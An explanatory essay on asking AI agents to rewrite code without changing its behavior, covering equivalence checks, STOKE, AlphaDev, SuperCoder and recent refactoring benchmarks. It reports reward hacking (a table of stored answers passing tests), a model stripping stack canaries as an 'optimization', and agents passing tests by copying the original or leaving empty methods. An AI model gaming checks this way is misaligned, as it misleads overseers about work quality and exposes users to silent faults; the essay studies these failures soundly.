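# Objectives that reward preserving behavior, and whether agents can be trusted with them

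## Preserving behavior as a constraint, and how it can be checked

Much software work consists of changing a program without changing what it does. A company wants its billing code to run faster, a maintainer wants to simplify a module that nobody can read any more, and a browser maker wants to move a component from C++ to a language that prevents certain memory errors. People now give many of these jobs to AI agents, which are language models that can read and edit files and run commands on their own. The existing program is the *reference program* and the agent's new version is the *rewrite*. Speed, size or clarity is a *secondary goal*, because an improvement counts only if the rewrite still behaves as the reference program does.

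With f for the reference program and f′ for the rewrite, the task is an optimization problem:

minimize cost(f′) subject to f′ ≡ f

The cost might be running time or lines of code. The sign ≡ stands for *behavioral equivalence*, which means that both programs show the same observable behavior on every permitted input. The part after "subject to" is a *hard constraint*. In *Position*, a paper about training neural networks, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) explain that a solution that violates such a constraint is inadmissible, whatever its score. The original program trivially satisfies the constraint, so it is preferable to a rewrite that runs a hundred times faster but gets one invoice wrong.

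The usual alternative is a penalty, which moves the requirement into the score:

minimize cost(f′) + λ × mismatch(f, f′)

Here λ is a fixed weight, so a rewrite can make up for errors by running faster. Suppose a careful rewrite takes 60 milliseconds and makes no mistakes, while a careless one takes 20 and is wrong on 1% of inputs. If each percentage point of error adds a penalty of 10 milliseconds, the careless version wins with a total of 30 against 60. Raising the penalty to 50 brings its total to 70, so the careful version wins. But under any finite weight, a sufficiently rare error adds almost nothing. Even with the penalty at 50, a third version that also takes 20 milliseconds and errs on one input in ten thousand has only half a millisecond added to its total, and beats both.

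Ramirez and colleagues give a small example in which no penalty weight recovers the constrained answer. The problem is to minimize cos(x) for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin(x) at or below some limit ε between 0 and 1. The solution is x = arcsin(ε), exactly at the limit. Replacing the limit with a penalty means minimizing cos(x) + c·sin(x). If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, which violates the limit, and if c is above 1, it is at 0, where cos(x) is at its largest. They also argue that constraints help accountability, because relaxing a stated limit visibly changes the problem, whereas lowering a weight passes for routine tuning. They accept that a penalty may be the better choice for a soft preference, and that in convex problems (roughly, those with a single valley) the correct weight does recover the constrained answer.

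They concede that a constraint satisfied on training data may not hold on new data, and this matters even more for programs. Nobody can tell whether f′ ≡ f just by looking at the two programs. In practice, an agent faces an *acceptance check*, a procedure that takes both programs and returns pass or fail, so it really minimizes cost(f′) subject to a pass. A *false acceptance* is a rewrite that passes although its behavior differs from the original's.

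### A discount of zero

False acceptances can be very small. Suppose a shop's code applies a 10 percent discount when nobody has specified one. Python marks a missing value with None.

```python
# reference program
if discount is None:
    discount = 10

# rewrite
discount = discount or 10
```

The rewrite is shorter and, to many eyes, nicer. The two versions compare as follows.

| Discount given | Reference program | Rewrite |
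|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 |

Python's "or" returns the value on its left only if that value counts as true, and zero counts as false, so a customer whose agreed discount is zero now gets 10 percent off. A test suite that tries None, 5 and 20 still passes after the change, and a coverage tool would report that it ran every line.

Haase and Dower (2015), in *PEP 505*, proposed a new Python operator for this situation and gave the same warning that "or" checks for any false-like value, not specifically for None. Their script found 449 "if" blocks that supply a default for None in the standard library of Python 3.7, so the temptation to use "or" comes up often. In a mailing-list thread also titled *PEP 505*, Foster (2018) quoted a message in which Jonathan Fine gave a real example of the same problem as the discount case. A library function for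 inserting an item into a sorted list takes an optional upper limit for the search, "hi", and uses the length of the list if "hi" is None. If that check were shortened to "hi or len(a)", a caller who passed zero would get a search of the whole list.

### The old program as the specification

Preserving behavior is an attractive objective for people who must oversee AI work. An agent's new code is hard to judge largely because someone first has to specify precisely what it should do, and mistakes in specifications are easy to miss. *claimcheck* (2026) illustrates this with sorting. If the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list will pass verification, since nothing in an empty list is out of order. The verifier checks code only against the formal specification, so it can't detect that the specification leaves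 out half of what the person wanted. Often there is no formal specification to check against. Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues (2026) observe in *Partial Contracts Suffice* that even safety-critical code rarely has machine-checkable specifications for its individual functions.

A reference program removes most of this work. Anyone can run the old program to see what the rewrite should return for the list 3, 1, 2, and the empty-list trick fails on the first try. *ProofWright* (2025) uses an existing program in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, as the specification for AI-written code that runs on graphics processors. The tool in *Refactoring and Equivalence in Rust* (2026) requires no annotations from the developer, because the code before the change serves as the standard. The overseer also doesn't need to understand how the rewrite works, which helps when the rewrite is long.

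One objection to using the old program as the standard is that its bugs become part of the standard too. Charalambous and colleagues show this with a function that should trim a box on both sides but doesn't reduce the height. A corrected version fails *full equivalence* because the height differs. They describe two weaker relations. *Partial equivalence* requires agreement only on inputs where the old version finishes running. *Conditional equivalence* requires agreement only where the old version already had a chosen property that marks the behavior worth keeping, so a repair can differ elsewhere. Their own checks also compare only what a caller can observe. One caller reads only the width of the box, so the repair changes nothing for it.

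But somebody has to state the property. If the reference program may be wrong, some of the specification work comes back, though perhaps only a little. It seems cleaner to port the program with its bugs first, then fix them in a separate change, without claiming that the fixed program is equivalent to the original.

### What counts as the same behavior

*Observable behavior* is whatever users or callers of a program can detect, and what counts as observable is a choice. The draft C++ standard, in its chapter *General principles*, lists only three things: accesses to memory that the programmer has marked "volatile", the data that the program delivers to be written into files, and the order of prompts and input on interactive devices. A compiler may change anything else inside the program as long as it preserves these, which programmers call the "as-if" rule. Running time is not on the list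 and can't be, because every change that made a program faster would then be a violation.

Kachroo, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *Functionally Equivalent or Not?*, divide the choice into four parts: the permitted inputs, the observables, the assumptions about outside services and files, and the rule for time-outs. Their observables are the return value, errors, effects outside the program, changes to data that the caller can reach, and whether the program finishes. Each observable has its own comparison rule, which may be exact equality or, for numbers, equality within a tolerance. They insist that all four parts be specified before the assessment begins, because otherwise someone could remove a mismatch by excluding the input that caused it. In the discount example, the rewrite differs from the reference program at zero, but the two are equivalent if the permitted inputs are only None and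 the numbers from 1 to 100.

Exact equality of behavior is often too strict a requirement, even for correct compilers. In *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, which describes CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, Leroy calls it too strong to be usable. The C language leaves some choices to the compiler, such as the order in which a program evaluates parts of an expression. A compiler may also delete a division by zero whose result is never used, so that a program that could have crashed no longer does. Leroy instead requires that if the source program never "goes wrong", every behavior of the compiled program must be a possible behavior of the source. This one-way requirement is called *refinement*. It allows the rewrite to do anything where the reference program does something the language leaves undefined. A rewrite can therefore satisfy refinement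 and still break the system of a user who relied on what the old version happened to do in such a case.

*Refactoring* is one family of these tasks. *Definition Of Refactoring* (Fowler, 2004) defines it as a change to internal structure that makes software easier to understand and cheaper to modify "without changing its observable behavior". *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) notes that repeated editing alone doesn't count as refactoring, which needs a structural objective as well as a preservation objective. This is the same constrained problem as before, except that the goal is to improve readability instead of reducing cost.

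### Why no procedure settles every case

No tool can take any two programs and always report correctly whether they are equivalent. If one existed, it could be used to decide whether any program P finishes. The tool would compare a program that simply prints 0 with one that runs P, discards its output and then prints 0. These two programs are equivalent exactly when P finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide for every program whether it finishes. Rice's theorem generalizes this result to every question about what programs do, as opposed to how their text looks, except questions whose answer is the same for all programs.

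This rules out only a universal checker. Many particular pairs, including the discount pair, are easy to check. But every real checker has to restrict the programs it handles, sometimes give no answer, or sometimes be wrong. For a hard constraint, a checker that cannot establish equivalence should reject the rewrite, which is the rule Leroy states for compilers. Such a checker will reject some rewrites that do preserve behavior.

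### Four acceptance checks, from weakest to strongest

Most projects check a rewrite by running their existing test suite, a set of inputs with expected results. Passing shows only that the rewrite meets the tests' expectations on those inputs. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) defines preservation strictly, as the same result or error and the same outside effects on every possible input, but in practice it accepts a change if each test in the project gives the same outcome as before. How many behavior changes this misses depends on the suite. Kachroo and colleagues examined 331 AI-written bug fixes that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of real software issues. Their tool flagged 109 as behaving differently from the reference fix, and running the code confirmed 94, or 28% of the total. The true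 share may be higher, since the tool may have missed some. A bug fix can differ from the reference fix and still be acceptable, but these results show that programs can pass the same tests and still behave differently.

*Differential testing* runs the original program and the rewrite on the same inputs and compares their outputs. It doesn't need expected results, so a generator can supply the inputs in bulk, which is called differential fuzzing. Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, used 1,000 inputs per whole program and 2,000 per function, and failed a rewrite on a single mismatch. About a fifth of the faulty rewrites they caught had passed the existing tests. A pass means only that nobody has found a difference yet, and how strong that evidence is depends on how the generator picks inputs. With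 2,000 independent random inputs, a test would miss an error that affects one input in a thousand about 14% of the time, and an error that affects one in a million 99.8% of the time. A generator that draws whole numbers evenly from a 32-bit range would almost never test a discount of zero, so good generators also try zero, empty lists and values on either side of each branch in the code.

A check can also reason about all inputs at once. In *translation validation*, an automatic tool tries to prove that a particular rewrite of a program is equivalent to the original, or refines it. Alive2 does this for changes made inside the LLVM compiler. Leroy shows that an unverified compiler can be made as trustworthy as one verified from end to end if a validator that has been proved correct checks each output and every output it doesn't approve is discarded. The argument doesn't depend on the author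 being a compiler, so it would also apply to an AI agent. If the validator is correct, a pass covers every input, within the tool's limits on loops, memory and language features. These tools can be more accurate than people. On a public collection of C programs, the checker by Charalambous and colleagues reported no false equivalences among the pairs it decided, and it found nine pairs that the collection had wrongly labeled equivalent.

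The strongest check is an *equivalence proof*, a formal argument that two programs agree on every input, which a small proof-checking program such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq) can verify step by step. A translation validator has to find such an argument on its own and fails when its methods are not enough, but a person or an agent can write an equivalence proof using whatever reasoning the case needs, and nobody has to trust the writer because the proof is checked. In ProofWright, an agent constructs the Rocq proofs. The Rust tool produces them automatically by translating the code before and after the change into simpler mathematical functions, and it aims to be fast enough to use while a programmer is editing. A proof that passes shows that a theorem holds for the mathematical versions of the two programs. Whether it also holds for the code that runs depends on the translation into mathematics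 and on every later step. The CompCert proof, as Leroy describes it, does not cover the parser, the assembler or the linker.

### Three ways for the constraint to fail

When a rewrite changes behavior and passes anyway, it matters how that came about, because the remedies differ.

Often the change in behavior is an honest mistake. The author, human or machine, was trying to preserve behavior and overlooked something, as with "discount or 10". *Articulate but Wrong* (2026), which studies language models that modernize old code, compares the resulting silent drift to the small faults that engineers deliberately plant in code to see whether their tests notice, except that here no developer intended the change. Rule-based tools make such errors too. In *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection*, Gheyi, Melo and colleagues (2026) collected 226 bugs in the rule-based refactoring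 commands of three popular Java editors. In 185 cases the resulting code didn't compile, so the error was easy to notice. In the other 41 it compiled but behaved differently. One command moved a piece of code into a separate function and took a list lookup out from behind the condition that guarded it, so a program that used to print "ok" now crashed. More testing helps against mistakes of this kind because the error has no connection with the choice of tests, so each new input is another chance to expose it.

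*Reward hacking* breaks that independence. It means scoring well on the measure used for reward without doing what the measure was meant to capture. If a test suite tries only None, 5 and 20, a table with three stored answers passes every test and is very fast. Even without malice, any search that keeps the fastest passing program will keep the table if it finds it. The calculation that 2,000 random inputs catch a one-in-a-thousand error 86% of the time no longer applies once the search has adapted the rewrite to those same inputs. Adding more tests of the same kind only makes the table longer. Fresh inputs that the author could not foresee work much better, and so does a check that covers all inputs.

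A check can also work perfectly while the equivalence relation omits something that matters. If the list of observables contains only return values, a rewrite that returns all the right values but leaks memory until the server crashes counts as equivalent. Charalambous and colleagues count a new memory leak as a regression for this reason, even when every returned value is unchanged. A stronger check doesn't help, because even a flawless proof of equivalence covers only the chosen relation. Somebody has to notice what is missing from the list. Security properties are easy to miss, because few lists include how long a computation takes or what data it leaves in memory.

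## STOKE: a search that puts correctness and speed in one score

A compiler speeds up a program by applying a fixed set of safe rules, such as replacing a multiplication by two with a faster shift of the bits. This improves the code but rarely produces the best possible version. *Superoptimization* instead searches among arbitrary sequences of machine instructions for one that does the same job faster or in less space. *Superoptimizer* (Massalin, 1987) introduced the idea with a tool that took a short piece of machine code and tried every sequence of instructions, shortest first, until one computed the same function. For the function that returns 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero, a C compiler used nine instructions and clever programmers used six. The search found a version with four instructions and no conditional jumps.

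A faster acceptance check let Massalin's search find longer programs. The first version compared programs as Boolean formulas, checking about 40 a second, which was enough to find programs of up to three instructions. Running each candidate on test inputs instead (−1000, 0 and 456, then every number from −1024 to 1024) raised the rate to 50,000 a second, and the search could then find programs of up to 12 instructions in several hours. Massalin later dropped the Boolean check altogether, inspected the programs that passed the tests by eye, and had yet to find an incorrect one. But every extra instruction multiplies the number of candidates, so trying them all stops being practical at about a dozen instructions.

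### Wrong bits plus running time

Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2012), in *Stochastic Superoptimization*, gave up on trying everything. Their program, STOKE, works on code for x86 processors, the kind in most desktop computers and servers. It makes a random change to the current candidate, such as swapping two instructions or replacing one, then scores the result and decides whether to keep it. A lower score is better:

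cost(f′) = eq(f′, f) + perf(f′)

The performance term, perf, estimates running time by adding up the typical delay of each instruction. The equivalence term, eq, measures how wrong the candidate is on a set of test inputs, 32 by default:

eq(f′, f) = sum over all tests of (wrong bits in registers + wrong bits in memory + error penalties)

STOKE compares only its observables, the registers (the processor's own small storage slots) and memory locations that later code will read. Every bit that differs from the reference program's output adds 1 point to the penalty. An illegal memory access or a floating-point error also adds 1, and reading an undefined value adds 2. Counting bits lets the search tell an almost correct program from a very wrong one, which a pass-or-fail result can't do. Schkufza and colleagues took this further by adding only 3 points for a correct value in the wrong register.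 On one benchmark, the version without this allowance did barely better than random guessing in the same time.

STOKE always keeps a candidate that lowers the cost. It keeps a worse one with probability

P(keep) = exp(−β × (new cost − current cost))

where β is 0.1. A candidate that is 10 points worse survives about 37% of the time, and one that is 50 points worse less than 1%. This rule comes from Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of random sampling methods, and it lets the search climb out of places where every single change makes things worse.

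Suppose the reference program returns x, except that it returns 1 when x is 0, perhaps to protect a later division. Candidate A always returns x and takes 1 unit of time. Candidate B handles zero correctly and takes 4 units. One of the 32 test inputs is zero.

| Candidate | Wrong bits | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: return x | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B: return x, or 1 if x is 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The wrong program, A, has the better score, so the search always accepts a move from B to A. It accepts a move from A to B with probability exp(−0.2), or about 82%.

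### A penalty during the search, a proof at the exit

A would win if the score alone picked the winner, which is a common problem with finite penalties. In STOKE the score only guides the search, with correctness as a soft term. For the final program correctness is a hard constraint: it must also pass a formal validator, which checks all inputs at once, so A is ruled out however fast it is. In a 2018 talk listed as *Invited Speaker 1*, Schkufza contrasted this with ordinary compilers, which use rules proven correct without guaranteeing speed. A stochastic optimizer searches for fast code and uses verification to "prove correctness after the fact".

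STOKE calls the validator only when a candidate makes no errors on the tests, because the validator is too slow to use at every step. A random search needs to try a great many candidates, and on the benchmarks the validator completed fewer than 100 checks a second, compared with almost 500,000 test runs a second.

This matters for candidate A, because STOKE draws its test inputs at random unless the user specifies otherwise. As with the discount of zero, random inputs would probably miss the one that exposes the error, and A would pass. The validator would then reject A and return a *counterexample*, an input on which the two programs disagree, in this case x = 0. STOKE adds the counterexample to its tests, so the cost function counts A's wrong bit again for the rest of the search. Schkufza and colleagues found that after only a few such failures, the tests predicted well whether the validator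 would accept a program.

STOKE's validator guarantees equivalence only within its model of the machine. It assumes, for instance, that code accesses its stack (the memory for a function's local data) only at fixed distances from one pointer. Its definition of equivalence also ignores hardware exceptions, though the paper describes adding them as straightforward.

### What the search found, and where it stopped

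STOKE's best-known result is for Montgomery multiplication, a routine that the OpenSSL encryption library uses for arithmetic on very large numbers. STOKE began with 116 lines of unoptimized machine code. Its rewrite was 16 lines shorter and 1.6 times faster than the output of gcc, a standard compiler, with full optimization (-O3). It was also slightly faster than the version experts wrote by hand for OpenSSL.

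gcc builds a 128-bit product out of four smaller multiplications, while STOKE's rewrite uses a single instruction. No series of small behavior-preserving edits leads from one version to the other, so a search limited to correct programs could not have found the rewrite. Even a search that allowed broken programs was too unlikely to reach it from the old code. An early version of STOKE regularly matched gcc but rarely matched the experts. Schkufza and colleagues therefore split the search into two phases. The synthesis phase starts from random instructions and scores programs only on correctness. The optimization phase starts from code already known to be equivalent and scores programs on both correctness and speed. Each phase had 30 minutes on a cluster of 40 dual-core machines.

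Counting wrong bits can also mislead the search. One benchmark rounds a number up to the next power of two, so a correct answer has a single 1 bit. A useless program that always returns zero is therefore wrong by only one bit per test. Synthesis failed on this benchmark and two others in the set of 25. The optimization phase, which started from working code, still produced rewrites about as good as the compilers'.

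The method handles only short code without loops, and the paper's settings capped a rewrite at 50 instructions. Given a loop that doubles every number in a linked list, STOKE could improve only the loop's body. It left in a needless copy to and from memory on every pass, and the resulting code was slower than gcc's.

### AlphaDev and sorting

Later work replaced blind random changes with learned ones. *Learning to superoptimize programs* (2016) kept STOKE's cost function, with an adjustable weight on each term, and trained a model to propose the changes. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes AlphaDev, a DeepMind system that writes a routine from scratch, one instruction at a time, and learns from a reward for correctness and low running time. Its routine for sorting three numbers has 17 instructions, compared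 with 18 in the best human version, and its routine for five has 42, compared with 46. For four numbers, it matched the human version's 28.

AlphaDev judged correctness by running tests, and how reliable those tests were depended on the task. For sorting three numbers, it tested all the unsorted sequences of that length. Code that only compares and moves values behaves the same way whenever their order is the same, and three numbers have just 13 possible orders, counting ties, so a finite set of tests can establish that the code is correct. AlphaDev also sped up a routine that decodes numbers in Google's Protocol Buffer data format, roughly threefold on single values. It tested that routine on 80 inputs chosen to cover common uses, which does not rule out errors on rare inputs.

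One of AlphaDev's optimizations shows why the permitted inputs need to be stated. It replaces the smallest of A, B and C with the smallest of A and B. These can differ, but an earlier step in the sorting routine guarantees that B is no larger than C, so here they are the same. Mankowitz and colleagues translated the routines for three, four and five numbers into C++ and submitted them for review, and they are now part of the LLVM project's standard C++ library. Sorting became up to 70% faster for sequences of five and about 1.7% faster for those longer than 250,000.

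The same team gave a STOKE-style search at least as much computing time as AlphaDev. Starting from scratch, the search failed to find the best sorting programs and in the worst case went through 31 trillion candidates, compared with at most 12 million for AlphaDev. Starting from a nearly optimal program, it matched AlphaDev on code without branches and used less computing, but AlphaDev did better on code with branches. Anyone speeding up an existing program already has one to start from, so the second comparison seems more relevant.

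### Language models rewarded for faster assembly

Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *SuperCoder*, gave the job to language models. Each task supplies a C program and the assembly code (machine instructions in readable form) that gcc -O3 makes from it, and asks for faster assembly. The 8,072 programs average 130 lines and include loops, so they are well beyond STOKE's range. Wei and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and training favors those that earn more reward. The reward is

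r = 0 if the rewrite fails to compile or fails any test, and otherwise r = old running time ÷ new running time

Training raised the share of rewrites that passed every test from 61.4% to 95.0%, and the average speedup over gcc from 1.10 to 1.46 times. Keeping the fastest correct program out of eight attempts raised the speedup to 1.93 times. Claude Opus 4, the best of the 23 models tested without this training, passed every test 51.5% of the time, with an average speedup of 1.43 times. When a rewrite failed or was slower than gcc's, Wei and colleagues counted the speedup as 1, since the user can keep gcc's version.

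SuperCoder gives no credit to a program that fails a test and requires nothing beyond passing the tests, whereas STOKE gives partial credit to broken programs but requires a proof at the end. Wei and colleagues also tried giving partial credit for passing some of the tests, and the average speedup was 1.38, compared with 1.46 without partial credit. They take this as a reason to reward speed alone once the tests pass, but the margin of error on the 1.46 is 0.12 either way, so the difference may be noise.

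The 95% is a test pass rate, with about nine tests per program. Nine random inputs would miss an error that affects one input in ten about 39% of the time. It helps that the tests run 96.2% of the lines and are not shown to the model, but nobody knows how many of the rewrites that pass are incorrect. Wei and colleagues say that existing equivalence checkers for assembly can't handle the control flow in these programs.

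Wei and colleagues sorted the edits that Claude Opus 4 had made in rewrites that passed all tests, and their appendix reports that it had removed the *stack canary* in roughly a quarter of the programs. This is a value that the compiler places in memory and checks before a function returns, so that the program stops if an overlong input has overwritten nearby data. Removing the check saves a few instructions and doesn't change what the program does on well-behaved inputs. They list the removal among the optimizations, next to loop restructuring. It breaks the constraint if the response to a malicious input counts as observable behavior.

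Later work has mostly continued to reward speed only when a program passes its tests. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same kind of reward for C++ programs, and notes that copying the input unchanged earns exactly 1. A rewrite that would double the speed is therefore worth attempting if its chance of passing is above one half. An incorrect rewrite does no harm if the tests catch it, but if it passes, it earns the full reward for its speed. *InCoder-32B* (2026), which presents a newer coding model, uses the SuperCoder benchmark and also judges correctness by the benchmark's tests.

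A looser gate can reduce correctness during training. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained models to write fast solutions to programming problems from scratch, and found that simply rewarding shorter running times lowered the rate of correct solutions by 2–4%. With better tests, steadier timing and a redesigned reward, their largest model produced solutions that were correct and at least as fast as the median human solution 50.4% of the time, up from 30.7% after training on correctness alone. Its overall correctness held steady. The reward in *RLPF* (2026) checks compilation, execution and correctness first, then ranks the correct programs by speed.

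Some recent systems check the rewrite against the original program. *AsmEvo* (2026), in which agents edit the machine code of programs for AMD graphics processors, tests each result against the original binary. *EPSO* (2025) optimizes small programs that run inside an operating system's kernel and keeps STOKE's final check, in which an automatic solver must confirm that the outputs agree on every input. If the check fails, it produces a counterexample. EPSO also adds a safety check, because the kernel rejects code that breaks its rules even if the outputs are right. Proofs of this kind are still slow. *Super-Analysis for Aggressive yet Scalable Compiler Optimization* (2026) reports that superoptimization with a solver takes hours for each piece of loop-free code.

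## Language models asked to simplify or speed up Python code

STOKE ended each search with a formal validator, and SuperCoder's training ran every rewrite against tests. Programmers who ask a language model to simplify or speed up Python code often use neither check. They read the answer and keep it if it looks right. Dristi and Dwyer used differential fuzzing to measure how often such rewrites change the code's behavior.

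The study used code from three public collections of programming problems, each with reference solutions and tests: all 164 functions in HumanEval, 100 functions from MBPP and 100 whole programs from APPS. Six models received each piece of code twice, once with a request to make it faster and once to simplify it by removing redundancy, which produced 4,368 rewrites. Five were open models with 13 to 32 billion parameters, and the sixth was OpenAI's GPT-4o. The fuzzer's inputs stayed within limits that GPT-4 had proposed and people had checked. Without such limits, a function that expects a positive number might receive a negative one, and a mismatch between the original and the rewrite on that input would mean little.

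Dristi and Dwyer excluded the 830 rewrites that failed to compile or timed out, so the failures that remain are ones a reader could overlook. Of the other 3,538 rewrites, 933 (26%) gave a different output from the original on at least one input. The table gives the percentage of rewrites that changed behavior. In each pair, the first number is for simplification and the second is for optimization.

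| Model | HumanEval | MBPP | APPS | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codestral | 24 / 27 | 36 / 51 | 40 / 42 | 35 |
| StarChat2 | 26 / 32 | 33 / 32 | 46 / 35 | 34 |
| CodeLlama | 33 / 31 | 24 / 23 | 27 / 16 | 26 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder | 13 / 18 | 27 / 18 | 30 / 28 | 22 |
| Olmo-3 | 19 / 14 | 13 / 9 | 44 / 28 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 9 / 20 | 16 / 27 | 20 / 29 | 19 |

On average, the models changed the code's behavior in about 26% of rewrites whether they were asked to simplify or optimize it, even though a faster program often needs a different algorithm. GPT-4o changed behavior more often when optimizing, on all three collections, while Olmo-3 and CodeLlama did so more often when simplifying. Rewrites of whole programs were riskier than rewrites of single functions, with 32% changing behavior for APPS compared with 22% for HumanEval.

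### The option to change nothing

Both prompts told the model to return the original code unchanged if it could not improve it safely. A model that always returned the original code would have scored 0%. So in all 933 cases, the model could have safely returned the original code but returned something else.

The models didn't necessarily ignore the instruction. Opting out helps only if a model can tell a safe change from an unsafe one, and these models had a single attempt and no way to run the code. A programmer who sees no danger in writing "discount or 10" has no reason to hold back, and most honest mistakes are ones the author hasn't noticed. The experiment can't distinguish a model that missed the risk from one that recognized it and went ahead, because both return the same faulty program.

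Dristi and Dwyer don't report how often the models returned the code unchanged. Unchanged code counts as equivalent, so every copy lowers a model's failure rate. If a quarter of the analyzed rewrites were copies, the 933 failures would have come from about 2,650 real edits, a failure rate of 35%. A weak model that often returns the code unchanged can have as low a failure rate as a careful one, which might explain CodeLlama's oddly low 16% for optimizing APPS programs.

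### What the tests let through

In practice most people would run the tests before accepting a rewrite. Of the 933 rewrites that changed behavior, 202 passed all the tests that came with the problem. This is the 22% that the tests missed, but someone who accepts whatever passes needs a different number, the share of accepted rewrites that are wrong. Assuming that all 2,605 rewrites with no mismatch also passed their tests, it is

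202 ÷ (202 + 2,605) ≈ 7.2%

The tests therefore reduced the share of faulty rewrites from 26% to about 7%. The true share is above 7.2% if some of the 2,605 failed a test, because fewer rewrites were then accepted in total. It is also higher if the fuzzer missed some differences, as it probably did. But it could be lower, because the comparison requires identical outputs, and a rewrite that adds decimal numbers in a different order can differ harmlessly in the last digit.

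The same calculation gives 5.6% for HumanEval, 6.8% for MBPP and 9.6% for APPS. APPS has the most tests, about 21 per problem compared with 3 for MBPP, and they still missed slightly more of the faulty rewrites. Dristi and Dwyer suggest that many of the extra tests run the same paths through the code. (Their counts have a small inconsistency: 100 APPS programs could yield at most 1,200 rewrites, and the results list 1,265.)

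If each rewritten function has about a 7% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, someone who accepts ten of them has about a 53% chance of accepting at least one that is wrong.

### Newer models and larger jobs

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and agents now do this kind of work in real projects. *Agentic Refactoring* (2025) counted 51,412 refactorings in AI-written changes to open-source Java projects, and refactoring was an explicit aim of 26.1% of the commits. It found small improvements in class size and complexity, but those metrics don't measure whether the programs still behave as before. Several 2026 studies did check behavior, using different methods.

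*From Cosmetic to Structural* (Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg, 2026) is the work most similar to the fuzzing study. The researchers asked an agent to make 24,620 single-file solutions to programming-contest problems easier to maintain. The agent used an open model with 30 billion parameters and could revise a file several times, but it never saw the tests. Its rewrites passed the tests for 82% of the Python files, 77% of the Java files and 62% of the C++ files. The failures include rewrites that didn't compile and runs that produced no file.

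In a second run on the same files, the agent also had a tool that listed *code smells* (signs of poor structure, such as overlong functions) and scored each file from 1 to 10. The share of Python files with a better score rose from 43% to 77%, but the pass rate fell by 2 to 9 percentage points in all three languages. With the tool, the agent renamed fewer variables and split up more functions, which is more useful but easier to get wrong. Hagatulah and colleagues point out that the comparison can't separate the effect of the score from that of having any feedback at all. Still, the result is consistent with an agent being given a clearer secondary goal but no better check that it has preserved the code's behavior. Training that rewards speed itself puts far more pressure on that check.

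In *CodeTaste*, Thillen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) tested agents on much larger tasks. They collected 100 refactorings that people had made in open-source repositories, averaging 92 files and 2,605 changed lines. They gave agents a detailed description of each and let them run the project's tests. A result counted as correct if no fewer tests passed, and no more failed, than in the worst of ten runs, five with the old code and five with the human refactoring. This allows for tests that fail at random, but because it compares only totals, it can miss a newly broken test if another test has started to pass.

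GPT-5.2 met this standard in 76% of the tasks, GPT-5.1 Codex Mini in 47% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 43%. GPT-5.2 did better than Sonnet 4.5 even though it ran the tests less often. Thillen and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 made targeted edits one at a time, while Sonnet 4.5 ran search-and-replace commands across the whole repository. A limit of $11 per task cut off 14 of GPT-5.2's runs, so some of its failures may be unfinished work.

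An agent that fails a test may still have understood what the code does. *SWE-Bench ProMax* (2026) identifies incomplete refactoring as the main problem. Agents change the central files correctly but don't update all the code that depends on them. Scale AI's *SWE Atlas*, which includes 70 refactoring tasks from 10 repositories, shows a similar pattern. Between 65% and 75% of attempts pass the tests, depending on the model, but many of those leave duplicate code behind or miss places that needed the change. Claude Fable 5 has the best result on its leaderboard, completing 55% of tasks in full.

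*SWE-Refactor* (Xu, Yang and Chen, 2026) also checks that the model made the requested change. Its tasks are smaller, such as moving a method to another class, and an automatic detector looks for the refactoring after the code has compiled and passed its tests. GPT-5.1-Codex succeeded in 151 of 200 tasks. It completed 83% of the single-step refactorings but only 13 of the 33 that combined two steps. In most of its failures, it made only part of the requested change or made a different one, so these failures are little evidence of whether it preserves behavior. The detector was useful when an older model, GPT-4o-mini, worked as a team of agents, because some of the team's rewrites contained empty methods but still compiled and passed the tests.

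An agent can also pass the tests by changing too little. *SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026), which used tasks closer to whole-program ports, found that some agents copied the original implementation to satisfy the tests. Only 5.4% of the 520 attempts met all the requirements.

*REFINE* (Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson, 2026) tested some of the newest models, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, by having each rewrite 450 Java files to remove code smells. A program compared the old and new text for warning signs, such as missing public methods, which other files may call, but the study ran none of the rewritten code. Depending on the model, 82% to 90% of the rewrites passed the combined check. A public method had disappeared in 146 of the 1,350 rewrites, 71 of them by Gemini.

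Waseem and colleagues also report that only 57% of rewrites kept certain critical assertions, the statements that stop a program when something is wrong. This result seems more likely to come from a quirk of the workflow or the check than from three models making the same choices. The count was exactly 257 of 450 for each of the three models, although they edited in very different styles, and prompting the same models directly gave 100% on a subset of the files. In the same comparison, the workflow did better on public methods, keeping them intact in 92% of cases, compared with 75% for direct prompting.

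| Study | Model | Typical job | Check | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dristi and Dwyer | GPT-4o | One function or short program | 1,000–2,000 generated inputs | 19% |
| Hagatulah and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder, 30B | One Python file | Hidden tests | 18% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-5.1-Codex | One method | Tests and refactoring detector | 25% |
| Thillen and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | About 92 files | Project tests | 24% |
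| Scale AI | Several | Several files | Project tests | 25–35% |
| Waseem and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | One Java file | Comparison of the text | 10% |

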